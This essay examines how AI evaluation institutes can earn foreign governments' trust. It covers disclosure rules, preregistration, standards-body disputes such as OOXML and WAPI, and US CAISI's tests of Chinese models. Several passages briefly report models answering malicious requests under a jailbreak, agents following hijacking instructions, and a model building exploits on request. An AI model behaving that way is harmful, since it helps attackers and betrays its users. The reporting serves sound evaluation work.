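The Network's best practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is mainly about what evaluators should record. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's answers and of any grading by another model. Evaluators should also document the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and every change to the prompts and the reason for it. The guide also recommends that they refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, typically 20–30% of the total, that they did not look at while refining.

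These records would let an outsider judge whether the test was fair. But the guide says much less about who should see them, and it recommends keeping questions or answers private so that developers are less likely to train on them. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps human users, which are among the tests where disclosure is most dangerous and foreign governments have a lot at stake.

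Canada's institute addressed publication in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which appeared on the website of its parent ministry, ISED. The paper recommends transparency by default, with exceptions for three kinds of material.

| Material | What the public should get | What evaluators should restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | A clear account of each | Details that would help someone misuse a model |
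| Dangerous questions and answers | How evaluators built and checked the set, and possibly artificial examples | The real set, which only vetted recipients with a legitimate need may see |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | A high-level description | The methods themselves, which may go securely to the developer or trusted government bodies |
| Questions that developers could train on | Part of the set | A large share, which evaluators keep for later tests |

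The advice on uncertainty matters when a result could embarrass another country. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If an institute announced that a domestic model had beaten a foreign one by 87 to 83, the difference might be due to chance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is more cautious. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which it published, proposes sharing information from biology tests more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. This means that whoever wants to publish must make the case for it, whereas the Canadian approach requires a case for withholding. The developers' caution seems right for a test question whose answer could help someone make a pathogen, but it would be a poor reason to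 withhold the number of questions or the margin of error.

Both proposals let a middle group of trusted recipients see more than the public, and choosing that group is a political decision. The Canadian paper gives the Network's members as examples of government bodies that could receive sensitive results. India, Brazil and other countries outside the Network might see only the public version.

Network membership would not guarantee access either. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) recommends that the two institutes share standards and testing software with the Network by default. But they would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because a leak could show people how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. They would not normally share test results before a model's release.

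### Committing to a test plan

An institute that cannot publish its test questions can still commit to its plan before it sees any results. The Network's glossary calls this preregistration and describes it as best practice. Evaluators agree on the experiments and review a draft of the report before they set up the model for testing.

Suppose an institute compares a rival country's model with a domestic one on 20 kinds of task. The models are equally good, but each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a misleading gap. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such gap is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). An institute that chooses its headline after seeing the results can use any gap it finds. If it chooses one comparison for the headline in advance, the chance of a misleading headline falls to 5%.

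Where the plan itself is sensitive, the institute can publish a hash of it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. The institute might publish the hash in March, run the test in April and show the plan to a Brazilian official in June. If the official's computer produces the same code from the plan, the institute has not changed it since March. (An official who distrusts NSA designs could ask for SHA-3, a hash function that NIST chose through another open contest.)

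The official still has to trust that the staff followed the plan and that the plan was fair. The staff could also have tested the model privately before writing the plan, which is easy if the model is already on the market. And an institute could publish hashes of ten plans, then reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. It could prevent this by numbering its plans in a public register and accounting for every one.

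### Letting a foreign expert inspect sealed tests

An institute could also let a foreign government send an expert to examine the secret material. For example, India could nominate a chemist to spend three days in a secure room at the British institute. The chemist would choose 60 of the 600 questions, read them with the answer keys and the model's graded responses, and leave all notes behind. The chemist would then publish a signed opinion on whether the questions measured what the report claimed. If the institute had published a hash of the question set before testing, the chemist could confirm that the set had not changed.

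This would show that a chemist India trusts had seen the questions and found them sound. India would still have to trust that the responses were genuine and that the chemist had not missed anything in three days. Other governments would also have to trust India's choice of chemist.

The US government tried a version of this with SKIPJACK. It selected five experts to analyse the secret cipher, and they reported no significant risk that a shortcut attack could break it. The cipher still looked strong for its key length when the government made it public in 1998, so the experts appear to have been right. Yet Smid recalls that their review changed few minds about the overall process.

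One likely reason is that the government had picked the experts. Another is that many critics objected to the escrow system, and a favourable report on the cipher could not resolve that objection. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the escrow system. An AI institute would do better to let the foreign government choose the inspector, and to let the inspector examine the grading and any unpublished results as well as the questions.

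### Releasing a random sample of retired questions

Questions that an institute no longer uses are safer to publish, since a developer gains little by training on them. Suppose an institute publishes a hash of a full set of 600 questions before first using them. When it retires the set, it uses the numbers from a national lottery to pick 30 questions for release. Outsiders can see that the institute did not control the choice, as with the public ceremony that Felten proposed for the Dual_EC_DRBG constants.

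If 60 of the 600 questions are badly written or slanted against foreign models, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only six are flawed, the chance is about 27%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the set had no widespread problem, but weak evidence that every question was sound. Readers also have to trust that the questions now in use are as good as the old ones, and that the staff graded the answers properly.

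Some questions never become safe to release. A question about a software flaw may be harmless once everyone has fixed the flaw, but instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous ten years later. If the institute leaves such questions out of the draw, a foreign government can't judge their quality from the sample. It would need a sealed inspection of those questions or a second laboratory to repeat the test.

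## Who may take part and who controls the tests

A foreign government that only inspects a finished test has no say in what the test measured. To influence that, it has to take part earlier, and bodies that call themselves open offer very different kinds of participation. Delegates with a right to attend can hear the arguments and make their own, and governments with a vote can help accept or reject the result. The people who write the questions, run the models and decide how to score the answers control the work, and a delegate can attend and vote for years without doing any of these things.

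The openness principle that helped the United States in the tuna dispute mainly concerns who may join and vote. ISO and IEC largely followed it when they considered a Microsoft file format in 2007 and 2008, but four countries still appealed the result.

### A fast track for Microsoft's file format

In 2006 ISO published the OpenDocument Format, an open-source rival to Microsoft Office's file formats, as an international standard. Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), partly because governments were starting to ask for standard formats when they bought software. It first took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry association, whose drafting committee included Apple, Intel and the British Library. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the text to the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. *OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) reports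 that the text was more than 6,000 pages long.

Ecma used the committee's fast track, which lets an outside organisation submit a finished standard instead of having national experts draft one. Countries had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards and then five months to vote. Both participating members and observers on the committee could vote. Approval required at least two-thirds of participating members' votes to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all national votes to be against. Abstentions did not count.

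OOXML failed both tests in the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007. Countries sent 3,500 comments with their votes, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with the comments. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for OOXML to pass.

| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour among participating members | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
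| Votes against among all countries | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

ISO (2008) credited the changes made in Geneva for the switch. Critics credited Microsoft's lobbying.

### Late arrivals

In the weeks before the first ballot closed, eleven observers became participating members, raising the number from 30 to 41. The rules allowed any observer to do this at any time. Nine of the eleven voted yes, one voted no and one abstained. *Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* (Updegrove, 2007) lists Cyprus, Côte d'Ivoire, Lebanon, Malta and Pakistan among the nine. Updegrove, a lawyer who writes about standards, opposed the approval.

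Without the eleven late arrivals, support among participating members in the first ballot would have been about 40% at most. If they voted the same way in the second ballot, removing them would still have left two-thirds in favour, as long as at least 28 of the 41 participating members voted yes or no. The late arrivals therefore made the first defeat look much closer than it was, but they may not have decided the final result.

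Many of them had also joined the subcommittee on document formats but then did not return its ballots, so it could not complete a single vote. A ballot there fails unless at least half the participating members return it, even if only to abstain. By 30 September 2007, just 7 of the 38 participating members had returned one of the ballots then open, according to the secretariat's memos in Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (2007).

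Rick Jelliffe, a standards specialist who defended the process, found that both camps were to blame. In one later ballot, 12 countries that had supported OOXML and 9 that had opposed it failed to vote. Updegrove replied that Jelliffe had mixed old members with new ones, and that seven of the nine late supporters had missed the ballot. That is fairly good evidence that most of the late supporters had joined for a single vote. It does not show that Microsoft told them how to vote, and Venezuela, one of the nine late supporters, later appealed against the approval.

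Something similar happened in Sweden, where the national standards institute let companies join the relevant committee for about $2,500. More than 20 joined in the days before the committee voted, many with strong links to Microsoft, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). The committee then backed OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. A Microsoft employee had emailed two partner companies, asking them to take part and mentioning marketing support. Microsoft's *Open XML*, its account of the episode, says the email broke company policy and the employee retracted it within hours. It adds that IBM had been urging companies to join and vote no, and that Google also joined late.

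The Swedish institute annulled the vote only because one participant had voted more than once (*SIS nixes OOXML approval*, The Register, 2007). The 20 newcomers had broken no rules. There was no time for a second vote, so Sweden abstained.

If membership is easy to get and requires no work, anyone with enough money or friends can change a result by recruiting members. The Network would face this risk if it admitted every country that asked and settled disagreements by vote. Suppose a testing method needs two-thirds of the vote and six of the Network's ten members support it. The method would fail with 60%, but if three more supporters joined the week before the vote, it would pass with 9 of 13, or 69%.

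A waiting period would prevent this. Updegrove considered barring new members from voting for about six months, but worried that the rule would shut out countries that have a real interest in a standard but learn of it late. These are likely to be poorer countries with few staff to follow committee work. A gentler rule would be to announce work on a method well in advance, fix the list of voters when the work begins, and still let latecomers comment.

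### The four appeals

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed by the 2 June 2008 deadline. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), a transcript of the official file, contains their letters and the replies from the heads of ISO and IEC.

Most of the complaints concerned the five days in Geneva. Ecma had prepared 1,027 responses to the countries' comments, and South Africa objected that delegates had discussed only 67 of them. By Brazil's count, delegates settled 838, or about 82%, through a default vote. South Africa compared this to writing a blank cheque. Brazil had prepared a proposal to complement an American one, but the chair refused to let its delegates present it, citing lack of time. India pointed out that nobody had yet distributed the final text, which the rules required within a month of the meeting, so it could not tell whether the contents gave it grounds to appeal.

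The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. Delegates had approved the voting method themselves, by 29 votes to none with 2 abstentions. The heads called the complaint about the final text "correct but irrelevant", because countries were supposed to vote on the original draft and the list of agreed changes. In their view, countries had to judge for themselves whether they had had enough time, and had expressed that judgement by voting. They added that Brazil technically had no right to appeal, because it was only an observer on the joint committee. Brazil had been free to attend and vote, but it could not put its proposal to the meeting or formally challenge the outcome.

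*ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) reports that none of the appeals won the two-thirds support needed from the boards of ISO and IEC. Soon afterwards six national members, including South Africa, publicly questioned ISO's relevance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

In *ISO TMB Recommends Rejection of OOXML Appeals* (2008), Updegrove accepted that the boards would probably find that ISO had followed its rules, but argued that this was not enough because a one-week meeting was so badly suited to handling more than a thousand comments. Jelliffe replied in the article's comments section that most countries had voted yes, so they evidently thought they had had enough time, and that a minority could not overrule them by saying it had needed more.

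Jelliffe has the better argument about whether the standard was valid. But a foreign official deciding whether to rely on an institution needs to know more than whether its decisions are valid. India and Brazil took part in a process with published rules and open membership, and both came away believing that nobody had properly considered their objections. An AI evaluation body that wants their confidence would have to show them both that it had let them comment and how it had dealt with the substance of their comments.

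### China's wireless standard

China has an older grievance over WAPI, a method for securing wireless networks that a group under its Ministry of Information Industry developed from 2001, when Wi-Fi's own security had serious flaws. In November 2003 China announced that all wireless network products sold there would have to use WAPI. The encryption algorithm was a state secret, and the government authorised only eleven Chinese companies to use it. A foreign manufacturer would have had to make a deal with one of them, which might well be a competitor. American officials objected, and in April 2004 China agreed to suspend the requirement and work through international standards bodies (Gao 2008, *WAPI*).

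That July, China asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI. The competing proposal, 802.11i, came from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association that writes the standards behind Wi-Fi. The first meeting to consider both was in Orlando, Florida, and the United States refused visas to three of China's five experts. ISO and IEC arranged a special meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005 to discuss both proposals. The organisers then took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out.

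Both proposals went to a fast-track ballot, which ended in March 2006. According to InformationWeek, 22% of the voting members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. Some members wrote that China had developed WAPI through a relatively closed process and had not disclosed its security algorithms. Others worried that it was incompatible with existing equipment. Some also complained about intense lobbying during the five months of voting.

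The Chinese developers protested that supporters of 802.11i had spread false information and violated ISO's ethics, as CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reported. They asked ISO to investigate what they considered a conspiracy led by Intel and the IEEE, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. ISO adopted 802.11i, but the China National Body later declared that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard.

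China's complaint about the visas was justified, because a meeting is not open to a delegation that cannot enter the country. But China would probably have lost the vote anyway, since WAPI's algorithm would have been just as secret if all five experts had reached Orlando. ISO delegates later raised a similar objection to the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, whose designers were slow to explain their reasoning. The visa refusals did give China a respectable reason to reject the result. The Network has held two of its main meetings in California, so it would have the same problem if it admitted a country whose scientists struggle to get American visas.

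### Accusations of bloc voting

By the late 2010s, the complaints came from American and European officials, who accused Beijing of flooding technical committees with proposals, pressing Chinese companies to vote together whatever the merits, and winning support from countries that depended on Chinese loans and equipment. *Global rivalry over leadership in ICT standardization* cites two American responses from 2021, a Senate bill on competition with China and a NIST study of Chinese influence on standards for new technologies. CAISI, which tests Chinese models, is part of NIST.

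There is some evidence of pressure on Chinese companies. In 2018 Chinese internet users attacked the computer maker Lenovo for favouring a rival technology over Huawei's in a 2016 vote on mobile phone standards, and Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company's loyalty. But Lenovo's vote also shows that the Chinese companies had not acted as a single bloc.

The best-known dispute at the ITU, whose voting members are governments, concerned "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed in 2019. Western governments and engineers argued that it would give states more control over users and duplicate the work of existing internet bodies. The ITU did not adopt it, even though a Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, led the organisation at the time. China also failed badly with WAPI in 2006, although that was early in its campaign for influence.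 These cases show that China lobbies hard and has sometimes lost, but they do not rule out bloc voting on less prominent standards, where hardly anyone outside the committee follows the votes.

China's defenders reply that Western companies and standards bodies have had more influence for much longer. German and American bodies have traditionally run more of ISO's committee secretariats than China has, and running a secretariat can matter as much as having a vote. When 20 countries responded to the first call for contradictions in OOXML, the joint committee's secretariat and central staff decided to start the ballot without holding a meeting about the responses. The American National Standards Institute, which ran that secretariat, had submitted a critical report on WAPI in June 2004, a month before China took WAPI to ISO. Nothing suggests that the institute handled either proposal improperly,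 but a Chinese delegate would hardly have considered it neutral.

Europe also has a structural advantage at ISO, because the 27 EU countries often coordinate their positions but still cast separate votes. When South Africa complained about "block-voting" in its OOXML appeal, it was accusing large multinational organisations of influencing national bodies.

A bloc is hard to prove from votes alone, because countries that agree vote the same way as countries that follow orders. Whether members also commented on the draft, sent experts and returned later ballots can be more revealing. Most of the late supporters of Microsoft's OOXML do poorly by that standard. Nobody has made a similar count for the countries that support Chinese proposals, so the charge against China rests more on anecdotes than the charge against Microsoft does.

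### Who ran the models in the Network's joint tests

The Network has not had this trouble with votes, since its members look for consensus. Who controls the work matters more there. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using published reports on three of the Network's joint tests. It also examines twelve African evaluation projects.

Their framework first divides power into two kinds. Design authority is the power to decide which harms to test, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on. A participant can have some design authority without infrastructure authority, for example by writing tasks that another institute runs and scores.

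The rest of the framework describes the consequences of this division of power for access, adequacy and independence. Access covers the terms on which a participant can use someone else's resources, including for how long. Adequacy is about whether the test is rigorous and suits the places it is meant to inform. Independence is the ability to choose a target, run the test, publish the results and continue testing, all without anyone's permission. This definition is demanding, because an evaluator that nobody directs would still not be independent if it had no way to run a model.

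Adan and colleagues checked who led each test, who ran models, and who contributed new tasks, measures or variations to the design. There are 29 records, one for each of the ten institutes in each of the three tests, except the test the United States missed. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three tests, and the other eight institutes each have a role in two.

| Institutes | Ran models in | Led or added to the design of | Led |
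|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | All three tests | All three tests | All three tests |
| Australia | Two tests | Two tests | None |
| Japan and the United States | One test | One test | One test |
| France | One test | Two tests | None |
| Korea | One test | One test | None |
| EU AI Office | One test | None | None |
| Kenya | None | One test | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

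The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Singapore led part of all three and ran many of the tests on its own software platform, while the United States led only once. Singapore is tiny, which suggests that the largest powers do not control everything, but it is also rich and had built the tools.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second test, in February 2025, its staff checked and analysed answers in Swahili. In the third, in July 2025, they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France's was the only other institute outside the leads to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and Kenya's staff used scoring guides that Singapore had written. The reports credit Kenyan staff as co-authors but do not record them running a model.

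Canada's staff translated test material, checked answers and wrote the analyses for Farsi and Cantonese, but no report records them running a model either. Canada is rich and has plenty of AI researchers, so a lack of money cannot fully explain this. In the third test, by contrast, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity evaluations that others had designed.

The division of work may affect the quality of results. In the third test, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member, so the Network tested two major Indian languages without an Indian institute. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools. They do not claim that this caused the failures. Their appendix gives a reason for caution, because in the second test the automated scorer disagreed with human reviewers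 most often on Japanese, although Japan co-led the language work and ran its own tests.

### Gaps in the record

Seven of the 29 records give no role for the institute, because the report on the first test, a pilot in November 2024, names only the three institutes that led it. Of the other 22, the two records for the American and European roles in the second test are based on weak evidence.

A missing record also does not prove that an institute did nothing. The leads may have described their own work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya may have run its tasks privately before sending them to Singapore, and Canada may have chosen translation because it had good linguists and saw no need to repeat Singapore's work. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute acted by choice or under constraint, and they plan to interview participants. Until they do, the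 safest conclusion is that outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether Kenya could have checked the results itself.

The African projects give some support to the wider argument. When African teams controlled the design but depended on others for computing or model access, they never had more than partial independence by the study's measure. This is partly true by definition, because the measure includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, money was not always the obstacle. South African universities built and tested a collection of tweets in five languages without outside funding, using their own computers and some paid cloud services. Hospitals in five African countries supplied pregnancy scans for a study led from Barcelona. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, yet the African partners had no recorded part in its design or analysis.

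### A strand for every participant

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand, such as a type of harm, deciding how it is measured and scored. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. If Kenya led a strand on fraud in Swahili, its officials would no longer have to rely on Singapore's account of the results.

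Direct access is realistic for many open-weight models. Google's Gemma 2, one of the models in the second test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose 405 billion parameters need about 810 gigabytes, or at least eleven such cards, which a small institute could rent for a few days. Direct access to closed models is harder to get, because developers have little reason to give ten governments special access.

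Staff may be a greater constraint than computers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group, assessed 24 countries from public information. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. An institute with three engineers could nominally lead a strand while Singapore's staff did the work, but its leadership would then mean little, like the late memberships in the OOXML vote. The report recommends giving more countries usable evaluation tools and standard methods. Many countries would need these before they could lead.

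Results would also be harder to compare if each of the ten institutes chose its own tasks and scoring rules, because the Network would have ten small studies instead of one large one. Rotating the lead among members would avoid this but take a long time. At two strands per test, as in the third test, the ten members would need five tests to lead once each. The Network ran three tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after that.

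A more modest version seems workable now. The lead institute could keep a common set of tasks, while each participant wrote the scoring guide for its own languages and reran a random sample of the tasks on its own or rented computers. Participants could also publish dissents from the lead's analysis. Kenya could then catch a wrong Swahili score or a mistake in how Singapore ran the model, and the results would still be comparable across countries.

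Even the full remedy would do little for governments outside the Network, because it gives control only to those already taking part. But the Network could invite a non-member to lead a strand without first deciding whether to admit it as a member. India is the obvious candidate, since the Network has already tested models in Hindi and Telugu and had trouble scoring both.

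## Independence from the home government and from the companies tested

An institute can be independent in some ways and not in others. A country can lead one part of a joint test, for example, but its institute still has little freedom if a minister at home decides what it may publish.

An institute's independence depends on its mandate, which is the task a law or a minister sets for it, and on who can appoint and dismiss its director. The size of the budget matters less than who can cut it at short notice. The institute also needs to be able to choose what it tests, publish its findings and get access to the models. Governments usually control all of these except access, which the developers of closed models control.

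A government can bias an evaluation body's published record without changing any scores. A minister can request tests of a rival country's models but not of domestic ones, or delay an unflattering report until the model is off the market. American tests of Chinese models are the best place to look for such effects, because CAISI published a series of them while the White House was tightening its control of the center.

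### Four assessments of Chinese models

CAISI began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, and the security gaps were wider still. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

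Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The word "modest" is debatable. Kimi scored 50.5% on one of the two cyber tests, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%, though they tied at 40% on the other. Kimi also beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks.

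CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only cyber. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

| Chinese model and publication date | American models compared | Tests | Main result | Statement by the Commerce Secretary |
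|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | In the press release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Behind GPT-5 on seven benchmarks, ahead on one in mathematics | None in the release |
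| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months behind the best American models | None in the release |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American models | A public benchmark and a simulated attack on a company network | 32% on the benchmark, against an average of 76% for the top American models | In a social media post |

The political message in the DeepSeek release came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom it quotes as saying that "American AI dominates" and that the result shows "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff had made a narrower claim, that DeepSeek's shortcomings may pose risks to developers, consumers and American security. To an official in Jakarta, American AI is also foreign, so Lutnick's argument applies equally to it. In July 2026 Lutnick posted that "CAISI's latest report" showed Kimi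 K3 behind America's leading models, but he omitted the British co-author and the word "preliminary".

Lutnick's boast did not affect the scores, and the V4 and Kimi K2 releases contain nothing similar. But most foreign readers who first encounter the finding as a boast won't make the effort to separate the two.

### Counting "CCP narratives"

CAISI reported in its DeepSeek release that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the American models did.

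A ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Eight false answers in a hundred against two is a ratio of four, and so is eighty against twenty, but the difference would matter a great deal to a school choosing a homework assistant. The Kimi K2 assessment was better because it reported the rates. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called the model "relatively uncensored" in the last three languages. It also warned readers not to compare the scores with the earlier ones, because it had added questions in between.

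By then, the measure had also changed from counting inaccurate and misleading narratives to counting "talking points", which could include true statements the party likes to repeat. CAISI presents the second score as a measure of censorship, although agreeing with a government is a different fault from refusing to discuss it.

The more basic objection is that the test looks for one government's opinions. Suppose an institute under a Chinese ministry announced that GPT-5 repeated four times as many misleading Washington narratives as a Chinese model, and its minister added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Nearly all American officials would dismiss the finding without asking to see the questions. A fairer test would include claims promoted by several governments, including the American one, and report each model's score on every set. Brazil might find that useful, since it has reason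 to worry about propaganda from more than one country.

CAISI studies Chinese models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points because President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* describes a government memo showing that the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English. The concern behind the tests is reasonable. The editor of the party's main journal has called AI an "action tool", in a passage that Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, reads as a plan to send party messages directly to foreign audiences.

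CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has sections on capabilities, agent security and safeguards but none on narratives. In August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick to complain that CAISI no longer published such results and to ask whether it would test for them again. An outsider might welcome the change as a move towards neutral measurement. CAISI might equally have been following another instruction from its superiors, in which case it is no freer to choose what it tests than it was in 2025.

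### How the V4 report arrived at eight months

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The estimates differ mostly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests.

CAISI combined its benchmarks with a method adapted from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

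p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI calculates the lag between American and Chinese models by comparing the dates when they reached the same ability.

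Everything here depends on summarizing a model with one number, which does not work very well for V4 Pro, as the averages of its scores show.

| Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public tests of software, science and mathematics | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| CAISI's public cyber test | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Two non-public tests | 45% | 61.5% | 78.5% |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, on the public tests outside cyber. It falls behind on the cyber test, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks, and on the two tests outsiders cannot inspect. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and the puzzles are the only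 test in their area. The two non-public tests therefore carry about 30% of the weight across the nine tests V4 Pro took, and together with the cyber test they carry half.

A suspicious reader in Beijing would be too quick to conclude from this that the Americans had found the gap where nobody else could look. Every model scored 90% or more on the three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly have separated them. Public questions also leak into training data, and a developer can choose which results to advertise. The pattern is what one would expect if V4 Pro had been tuned to the public tests, but also if CAISI had picked unusual private ones. CAISI can keep PortBench's questions private for the usual reasons, but letting an engineer from Singapore or Brazil see them would help to tell the two explanations apart.

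CAISI's cost comparison is narrower than its headline suggests. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison, because CAISI excluded any that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. Excluding the more expensive models removed those that V4 Pro would undercut most. This makes sense when comparing the costs of two similar products, but a hospital in Nairobi deciding whether to pay for the best American model would also want to see how V4 Pro's costs compare with that model's. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out both non-public tests, one for technical reasons and the other because CAISI's method could not yet handle the scoring.

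A similar cost comparison in 2025 had favoured the Americans, with one American model costing 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best. The method therefore produced results in favour of both sides within eight months, which is some evidence that CAISI didn't choose it to get a particular result.

### CAISI's side of the argument

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its setup.

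For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, without which the model's scores fell by 5–10%. A tester trying to make a Chinese model look bad would have left it out. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. No publicly known attack hijacked the model, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, though it complied with every request to build exploits with no stated malicious purpose.

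These findings are some evidence of independence, since a center that only wanted to disparage Chinese products would not have published them. They would be stronger evidence if it were clear which answer Washington wanted. A finding that a Chinese model is weak supports Lutnick's boast, while a finding that it is strong supports the case for export controls and a bigger CAISI budget.

The method does favour American products in one way. In the tests of safeguards and security, CAISI ran the closed American models as the public gets them, including extra filters that screen requests and answers. It ran the Chinese models as bare weights on its own machines, not through the companies' online services, which may have filters too. CAISI warns that tests of those services could come out differently. Bare weights are the right thing to test for a bank that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers.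 For someone using Z.ai's app, the test leaves out any filters the company adds, so the comparison may make the app look less safe than it is.

Chinese developers could reduce doubt about CAISI's results by publishing more of their own. Z.ai reported none on cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards, so there were no developer figures to compare with CAISI's on those subjects.

### Does a British co-author help?

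The Kimi K3 assessment carried the names of two governments. Whether this makes it more credible depends on how closely the reader thinks those governments act together.

In the earlier example, a warning from a tester with an even chance of acting for its state raised the reader's belief that a model is unsafe from 0.5 to 0.63. A second signature from an equally suspect institute can raise it further, assuming an honest institute would refuse to sign a false report. If the two governments decide separately, the chance that both institutes are acting for their states is only 0.25, and the reader's belief rises to 0.74. If the reader thinks the British government does whatever the American government wants, that chance stays at 0.5 and the second signature leaves the reader's belief at 0.63.

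Beijing is probably close to the second case, because Britain and the United States share intelligence and both belong to a Network that China is not part of. An Indian or Brazilian official might be somewhere in between. The joint release does not make it easier to see Britain as a separate check. It appeared on NIST's website with charts credited to CAISI and NIST, and it does not explain which institute ran which test.

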